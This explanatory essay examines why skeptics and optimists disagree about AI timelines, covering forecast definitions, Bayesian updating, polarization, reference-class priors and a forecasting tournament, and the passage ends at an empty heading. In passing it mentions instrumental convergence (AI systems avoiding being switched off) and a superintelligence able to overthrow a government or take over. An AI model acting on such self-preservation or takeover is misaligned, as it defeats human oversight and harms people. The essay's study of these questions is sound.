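# Why skeptics discount claims about AI capability, and what evidence would change their minds

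## What do skeptics and optimists disagree about?

Researchers, economists and philosophers who follow the same news disagree widely about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and how much it will change the world. Some expect AI to surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. Others expect decades of gradual change, and a few think that present methods cannot produce human-level intelligence.

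In this dispute, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Either could in principle arrive without the other, because transformative AI is defined by its effects and superintelligence by its ability. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. An optimist expects transformative capability within a few years. A skeptic thinks it is unlikely to arrive soon, or expects its effects to be slow or limited.

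Optimists in this sense may still worry about where AI will lead. One of them is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause.

### What a forecast has to state

Nobody can check the prediction that AI will soon be smarter than people, because it doesn't define "smarter," give a date or state a probability. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a forecast that includes all three. He gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls this milestone artificial general intelligence (AGI).

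The 50% date is the median, so Alexander thinks AGI is as likely to come by 2034 as to come later or never. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he puts a quarter of his probability on the next eighteen months, or about 17 percentage points a year. He spreads the next quarter over seven years, at under 4 points a year, and the one after that over eleven years, at just over 2. The rest falls after 2045 or on "never". Unless some later year has an unusual spike, the most likely year is around 2027, seven years before the median. Many timelines have this lopsided shape. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, attributes the long tail partly to slower growth in computing power and research staff in later years. Two headlines can therefore seem to disagree when one gives a forecaster's most likely year and the other gives the same forecaster's median.

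In debates about AI timelines, milestones cause more confusion than dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be timing: an AI system with given capabilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the moment AI runs AI research without people, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. Capability milestones also differ. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is *much* better than the best humans, although other writers also use the word for top-expert-dominating AI.

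Some prominent forecasts give a milestone and a date but no probability. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to the definition quoted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Without a probability in that passage, a reader cannot tell how much a miss should count against the company.

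Many forecasts are also conditional, usually on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Someone who expects governments to step in can give later dates without disagreeing about the technology. Forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little, and Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because the evaluation group METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up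 research inside Anthropic.

### The optimists' three claims

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the optimists' case into three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will speed up progress dramatically.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
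3. Superintelligence will then transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so a person can think every step is likely and still think the whole sequence is unlikely. Suppose someone gives automated AI research a 70% chance, rapid superintelligence a 70% chance if that happens, and rapid transformation a 70% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is then only about 34%.

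On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the length of a step close to the second claim, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than one year, 50% less than four, and 75% less than ten. His median for diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, is longer. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. Williams describes a similar but much faster sequence.

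Optimists about AI's future may agree with skeptics about the failures of current systems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has improved so fast. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) granted that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything. He remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

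### Where skeptics get off

Some skeptics deny that current systems have the abilities reported. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, though his latest statement is milder than his reputation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) accepts the proof and calls the news "truly, genuinely amazing". But he denies that AI could have done it without months of expert human guidance, and he doubts that a method built on mathematical proof-checking tools would carry over to medicine or business.

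The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* takes a harder line, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to learn quickly and efficiently, and argues that current systems learn very slowly and that making them bigger will not help. The post was written about seven years before the end of 2032, so it predates the mathematical results of 2026. Those results do not affect its main premise, because a system can prove a great theorem and still learn inefficiently.

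The technology writer Ramez Naam takes a middle position, finding AI systems impressive but arguing that the usual charts exaggerate what they can do. These charts show time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

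Other skeptics accept AI's abilities but doubt the predicted speed and scale of change. Williams calls this position "responsible scepticism" and leans toward it. Responsible skeptics expect slower recursive self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual change than optimists do. But they don't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stall, or suppose that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them.

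People in this group dispute different claims in the argument. Naam questions the first. According to a summary by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam holds that AI automates only short stretches of AI research and that returns to research diminish. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings about Anthropic but still declined to follow the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli points out that faster AI research is evidence for the first claim, while many people with long timelines were disputing the second. They think that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which a superhuman AI researcher could not simply generate. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does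 not claim to have settled the matter.

Skeptics about diffusion focus on the third claim. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The title misleads people, so they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan has kept to this position. In September 2026 he predicted that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. In the same note he argued that recursive self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence, so he also doubts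 the second claim.

Williams thinks responsible skeptics should concede that the optimists may be right, because none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive. He also thinks they should concede that the best of these arguments challenge the predicted speed and scale of change, but not its direction.

### Is the dispute philosophical?

Fisher and Severini, two scholars in Georgetown University's government department, divide the field in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) into "transformationalists", who believe that AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much certainty a person claims. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist who sees exponential progress as close to a law of the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one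 who thinks superintelligence is likely but not guaranteed. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but reach different conclusions from transformationalists. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what period a technological prediction can sensibly cover, and whether innovation will overcome the bottlenecks that hold it back. They think none of these can be settled by scientific proof, and conclude that the debate is fundamentally about history and philosophy. Their best example is the long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis over whether progress follows an exponential curve or an S-curve that flattens out. Both men fit curves to historical data, but early data are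 consistent with either shape. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, whereas Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts long-range predictions. In The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, she also argues that a technology executive's forecast is a command in disguise, which comes true if enough people reorganise their companies around it. Fisher and Severini have a related worry, that belief in inevitable AGI drives companies and states to race for it.

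Their diagnosis only partly fits the skeptics of late 2026. Williams's responsible skeptics already concede that machines could in principle match human abilities, so they no longer disagree with the optimists about non-biological intelligence. Most of the optimists in this debate give probabilities rather than speak of destiny, and they also change their views in response to evidence. Patel says that in early 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he changed his mind within three months. If his timeline had followed from a philosophy of history, a few months of results in mathematics should not have shifted it so far.

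Still, Tadepalli's objection shows that the diagnosis is partly right. Measuring one step in the process doesn't change a person's assumptions about the next step. Whether superhuman AI research leads quickly to superintelligence is a factual question, but nobody has yet observed a case, and until someone does, people will answer it largely from analogy and background belief.

### Forecasts in late 2026

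The forecasts below date from November 2026, except Alexander's, which is from June. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on November 27.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows development | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
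| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | In 2027 | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
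| Erdil, in Patel | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no figure |
| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2034 | 50% |

Only a few of these rows are comparable. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project forecast the same milestone for the same year and differ modestly. Erdil and Kokotajlo also forecast the same event, but their gap is wide enough to make Erdil a skeptic and Kokotajlo an optimist. Patel had expected the two to debate, but found less disagreement than he expected. Both said that the difference between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either figure was high enough for society to need a plan. The table probably leans toward the optimists, since skeptics about abilities or diffusion seldom publish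 dated probabilities.

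## Can people see the same evidence and reasonably stay apart?

They can, and some simple arithmetic shows how. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is easiest to use with odds in place of percentages (a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70):

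posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a skeptic gives superintelligence within five years a 1% chance and an optimist gives it 30%. Both then learn of a result they consider five times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by then as if it won't. The skeptic's probability rises to about 4.8% (odds of 1:99 become 5:99), and the optimist's rises to about 68% (30:70 becomes 150:70). The gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 63, although they agreed about the evidence and neither made a mistake.

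Further results of the same strength widen the gap a little more and then close it:

| Results seen | Skeptic | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 68% | 63 |
| 2 | 20% | 91% | 71 |
| 3 | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |

Measured in odds, the disagreement stays the same size, with the optimist's odds about 42 times the skeptic's in every row. The table assumes that each result is independent evidence. Ten proofs in one branch of mathematics provide less evidence than ten independent results, because anyone who has seen the first few will expect the rest.

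### How one event can push people in opposite directions

The skeptic and the optimist in this example agree on the likelihood ratio. Real disputants often disagree about it, and they may have good reasons. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead, but they have different background beliefs about who is playing white. Alice believes it is Smith and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes it is Jones and concludes that Jones is stronger.

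The three psychologists work out when people who agree on how the relevant factors are connected can rationally move apart after seeing the same evidence. If other factors affect the evidence only through the disputed claim, everyone's beliefs must move in the same direction. If another factor also affects the evidence directly, and people disagree about that factor, their beliefs can rationally move apart.

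Jern and colleagues' main example is a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and another finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues show that this could follow from Bayes' rule, though psychologists usually attribute it to bias. Readers have a reason to discount the unwelcome study if they think that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect to find. For example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. With the probabilities assumed in the paper, reading both studies raises her confidence to about 88%. Bob, whose starting beliefs are the reverse, goes from 20% to about 12%.

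When an AI company announces that its newest model is too capable to release, people who think companies are mostly candid about such things will take the announcement as evidence of rapid progress. Those who think companies talk this way when they need investors will give it little weight, or may even suspect that ordinary progress has slowed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) starts from a background belief of this sort. It treats the idea of existential risk from AI as inflated by a speculative bubble and mainly a distraction from the concentration of computing power. A reader who shares that view has little reason to change their mind because of a developer's alarming statement.

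Background beliefs also affect what people conclude from undisputed results. Marcus and Patel both accept the recent mathematical results but disagree about how far such success carries over to other work. The likelihood ratio these results provide for wider claims about AI should therefore be close to 1 for Marcus and much higher for Patel.

Polarization can be rational, but that doesn't show that any particular case is. Jern and colleagues offer their reading of the death-penalty study only as a possibility that the data don't rule out. In their own experiment, 417 people saw how common four fictional diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then received two contradictory test results. In one condition, the starting frequencies made one result much more believable than the other, so Bayes' rule called for greater certainty. When participants also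 had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. The difference between conditions was in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but many participants still updated incorrectly.

Some evidence suggests that the AI dispute has this structure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for where optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradict each other. On existential risk, claims about present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, and forecasts 25.7%. On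 jobs, forecasts made up almost half of the roots. The study concerns risk rather than capability, and most of the speakers were not answering each other. Still, when Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, they found that the two agreed about the current state of the technology and that one root of their disagreement was whether capability will arrive gradually.

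### Why Aumann's theorem does not settle the matter

A famous result seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows *that*, and so on without end.

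Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, reaching agreement takes longer, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They have to revise their estimates and exchange them again, and the theorem implies that they will continue until they agree.

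In the AI dispute several of the conditions fail:

- **The same priors.** The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. If so, a 1% prior and a 30% prior both reflect earlier evidence, and patient discussion ought to bring them together. Aumann was less sure. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and counted this as evidence against Harsanyi, though not conclusive evidence.
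- **Trust in the other person's reasoning.** Aumann noted that people may suspect each other of systematic bias. A skeptic who thinks that AI researchers are caught up in their own excitement will not treat their confidence as a summary of good evidence.
- **Known posteriors for one event.** Nobody can know the posteriors of skeptics who publish no probabilities, and the theorem has no application to two people who mean different events by "AGI".

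Kokotajlo and Erdil came closer to the conditions than most, because they gave each other figures for the same event. But they did so in a single conversation, far less than the repeated exchange Aumann describes, and they may not have started with the same priors.

### How low should the prior be?

If priors matter this much, a skeptic needs a reason for choosing a low one. The usual reason is what Williams calls "default scepticism", the argument that crazy things rarely happen, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the optimists predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. This is plainly right about the odds, since a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%. Which claims count as extraordinary remains open, and depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a person uses to set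 the starting rate.

One obvious reference class is earlier predictions about AI, many of which failed. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about an intelligence explosion, nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement or the other phenomena that the catastrophic scenarios require. In November 2026, METR judged that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic. This is not yet sustained self-improvement, but it is some evidence in that direction.

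The fullest reply to the case for a low prior is an older one, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had commissioned several of the studies he relies on. He admits that his first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild. He suggests that "too wild" usually means that some simple, relevant way of looking at a claim makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups do not become the next Google, whatever their founders think. He then tries several such ways of looking at AI.

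The least favourable prior comes from counting centuries. Karnofsky defends a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history. If humanity's past and future together span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He answers that this century is not a random draw, because computers are new and most economic growth has happened in the last two hundred years, but he concedes that the adjusted prior is still only about 1 in 1,000. Raising it to 15% would take evidence about 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

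The burden of proof is much lighter if the starting estimate comes from counting years of effort. Suppose someone knows only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded. The field dates from 1956, so the next few decades will add a lot to the total effort, and past failure makes success in that time less unlikely than thousands of years of failure would. A report using this approach put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060. Moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7.

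On the failed predictions, Karnofsky cites a historical review that found excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. So there was one period of excessive forecasts about human-level AI, not the many that skeptics often suppose. This leaves aside how more recent forecasts turned out. Karnofsky also objects that rules such as "distrust anyone who says their cause is hugely important" are too general, because if some generation lives through the most important century, people who follow these rules will reliably fail to notice.

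None of these reference classes is the correct one, but a person who is unsure which to use can average the priors they imply. Giving equal weight to a class that implies 1 in 1,000 and one that implies 13% produces a prior of about 6.6%, almost all of it from the higher figure. Even with 90% of the weight on the lower figure, the prior is 1.4%. To keep a prior near 1 in 1,000, a skeptic has to be almost certain that the more hopeful comparisons are wrong.

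This gives limited support to the optimists of 2026, because their forecasts are much bolder than Karnofsky's. He was defending the prospect of transformative AI this century, and gave it only a little over 10% by 2036. He acknowledged that the steady growth of the world economy made him skeptical of anything that soon. Kokotajlo gives more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029. Even if the 8% for AGI by 2036 were the right prior for that much more demanding claim, the evidence since 2021 would need a likelihood ratio above 11 to raise it past 50%. Recent results may well be that strong, but a weaker burden of proof for the century doesn't establish that they are.

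### Are forecasts of smarter-than-human AI baseless?

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi is not content with a low prior. In a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, she calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030 completely baseless. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

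1. The claim depends on machines soon being able to build machines smarter than us.
2. Nobody can tell you exactly what operations such a machine would carry out, because anyone who knew would have built one already.
3. So the claim is purely speculative, and there is no rational basis for concern.

Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, replies that Hattiangadi's argument proves too much, because it would apply to every technology that does not yet exist. Economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect much of it to come from new technology. Häggström also recalls that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By August 1939 Einstein and Szilard were warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. On Hattiangadi's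 reasoning, that warning had no rational basis, because nobody had built such a weapon.

Hattiangadi's second step asks for the exact operations, which nobody could have supplied for a bomb in 1939. A defender could say that the 1939 letter is a poor comparison because physicists had already discovered fission and so knew the mechanism, whereas nobody knows how to make a superintelligence. But this defence gives up the original argument, because it asks only for a known mechanism and not for the exact operations. To get from the second step to the third, Hattiangadi needs the further premise that nobody can have good grounds to expect a technology without knowing how to build it. The growth forecasts are a counterexample to that premise, because economists can extrapolate from a long record of invention without naming the next invention.

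AI itself is an even better counterexample. Developers train a modern AI model and then study what it has learned, rather than writing out its operations. They built systems that prove difficult theorems without first being able to say exactly how they would do it. The argument's second step was just as true of those systems before they existed.

So Häggström is right about the argument as she states it, but a more modest version still holds. If nobody knows what the remaining steps are, that is a reason to be unsure of dates, and perhaps to give less probability to a date as close as 2030. Häggström accepts that future technologies are hard to predict, and he offers no probability of his own in reply. Critics can also challenge particular assumptions, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil do when they review those left unstated in scenarios of existential risk from AI. That takes more work than calling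 the whole subject baseless, but it can show which forecasts deserve less weight.

### What people should expect to believe later

Bayes' rule also limits how people can expect to change their minds. A person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one.

Suppose that, for the skeptic with the 1% prior, the result has a 50% chance of appearing within a year if superintelligence is near and a 10% chance if it isn't, which is the likelihood ratio of 5. The skeptic should then expect a 10.4% chance of seeing the result, which would raise the belief to 4.8%, and an 89.6% chance of not seeing it, which would lower the belief to about 0.56%. The weighted average of the two is 1%, the same as the prior. The skeptic can predict that the belief will probably fall, since it does so about nine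 times in ten, but the occasional large rise balances the many small falls. If the skeptic expected the belief to end up higher on average, the current 1% would already be too low.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to existential risk from AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that people became much more worried whenever an impressive new model came out, even when they had expected it to be impressive. Under the rule, nobody should give more than a 1-in-*x* chance to their own probability ever growing *x*-fold. Someone who puts AGI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, as the forum post does, should therefore see less than a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should see no more than a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

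Carlsmith uses himself as an example of the mistake. In an earlier report, he estimated a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then. These figures implied that if he ever saw such systems, he would on average put the risk at about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he concluded that 5% had been too low.

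The same check works for forecasts of capability. If a skeptic says that a certain achievement would change their mind, and also thinks AI will probably manage it next year, they should make most of that change now. Patel's change of mind over the results in mathematics is consistent only if Patel had thought such progress unlikely.

Carlsmith describes an exception to the idea that people should expect their views to move toward what they already think is true. Someone on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be deadly. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. Similarly, a person can expect to grow more worried about AI while thinking that things will probably go well. But the likely rise in the example is only two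 points, so it does not justify a jump to 50%.

It is hard to tell whether someone else is breaking the rule. The AI Futures Project's two moves toward earlier dates in 2026 could easily reflect two real surprises. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a statistical test. Under Bayes' rule, beliefs must move, on average, by as much as uncertainty falls. A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30% and 60% moves a lot without becoming more certain, which over a long series suggests overreaction to the news.

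People can often foresee that reading one side's books will move them toward that side. Jern and colleagues' account does not cover this predictable drift, because their two people cannot predict which way their own beliefs will go. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person cannot be sure how to respond to it. In a word puzzle with some letters missing, for example, someone who finds a word that fits knows that the puzzle has a solution. Someone who finds none may have overlooked it, and should stay close to 50% confident that there is one. The search can only help, yet average confidence rises over many puzzles. An enthusiast who looks for things AI can do is in a similar position, because a success is unmistakable while a failure may only mean a bad prompt. A skeptic who looks for blunders will find unmistakable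 ones. Both may learn something true from each search and still drift apart in a way that either could have predicted.

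## What happened when the two sides tried to persuade each other?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue about AI for eight weeks. Half thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, and half thought it a serious danger. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group changed its views much.

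The participants argued over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Someone who expects harmless superintelligence in 2030 would count as a skeptic here, so the headline result doesn't show directly whether argument can change forecasts of AI capability. It is still somewhat relevant, because these skeptics also expected AI's effects to come slowly. They all put the chance of a year of 15% world economic growth by 2070 at about 11% or less, while the concerned participants all put it at 15% or more.

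The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and two domain experts. They came from a tournament the institute had held in 2022, where experts and superforecasters had also failed to persuade each other. Each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected all of them to put the chance above 10%. Recruiting for this group started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project. The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so the initial gap between the groups doesn't show what experts in general think.

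The organisers asked the skeptics to begin by reading Karnofsky's series of essays on why this might be the most important century. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Most skeptics attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

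### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Measured as odds, the concerned median was about 333 times the skeptical median at the start and about 208 times at the end. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved toward the other side depends on which average is used.

Persuasion explains little of the change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that AI would take over without promptly wiping people out. A fifth went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens*' record of driving other human species extinct was less bleak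 than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their estimates had started at one in a hundred million. This forecaster noticed that there was perhaps a 50% chance of revising the figure within seven years, almost certainly upward, and concluded that it must already be too low. Carlsmith's consistency rule leads to the same conclusion, and applying it required no new facts about AI.

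Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run joint studies that showed when each side's intuition held, while the AI forecasters had mostly each other's arguments to consider.

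### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the 2022 tournament, Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. The institute designed the new project partly to test this. At the end, it asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched well. Concerned participants gave the same three arguments for skepticism as the skeptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and theory without real examples deserves little weight. The skeptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

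Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their analysis and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group still misunderstood them.

Lack of expertise is harder to rule out. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who find the worry implausible may not bother to learn about it. The skeptics in the eight-week study did the reading and stayed near 0.1%, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But the concerned group were specialists and the skeptics were mostly generalists, so the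 study can't separate expertise from outlook. Eighty hours may be a poor substitute for years in the field, which may also attract people who were already worried.

### How the study scored cruxes

If the two groups disagreed only about what would happen in the next few years, their views would eventually converge as events unfolded. To test this, participants and organisers listed about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened.

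Call the catastrophe U and the crux event C. By the averaging rule that Carlsmith applied, these answers also fix what a person should believe if the event does not happen:

P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The value of information (VOI) is the amount one person should expect to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)]

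KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. This measure gives changes among very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance still has little uncertainty to remove, so the study also expresses each VOI as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

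The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer together the answer should bring two people:

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

Here D is the disagreement between one person's probability *p* and the other's *q*:

D = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux event is, so *w* is a compromise, the probability corresponding to the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

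### A worked example

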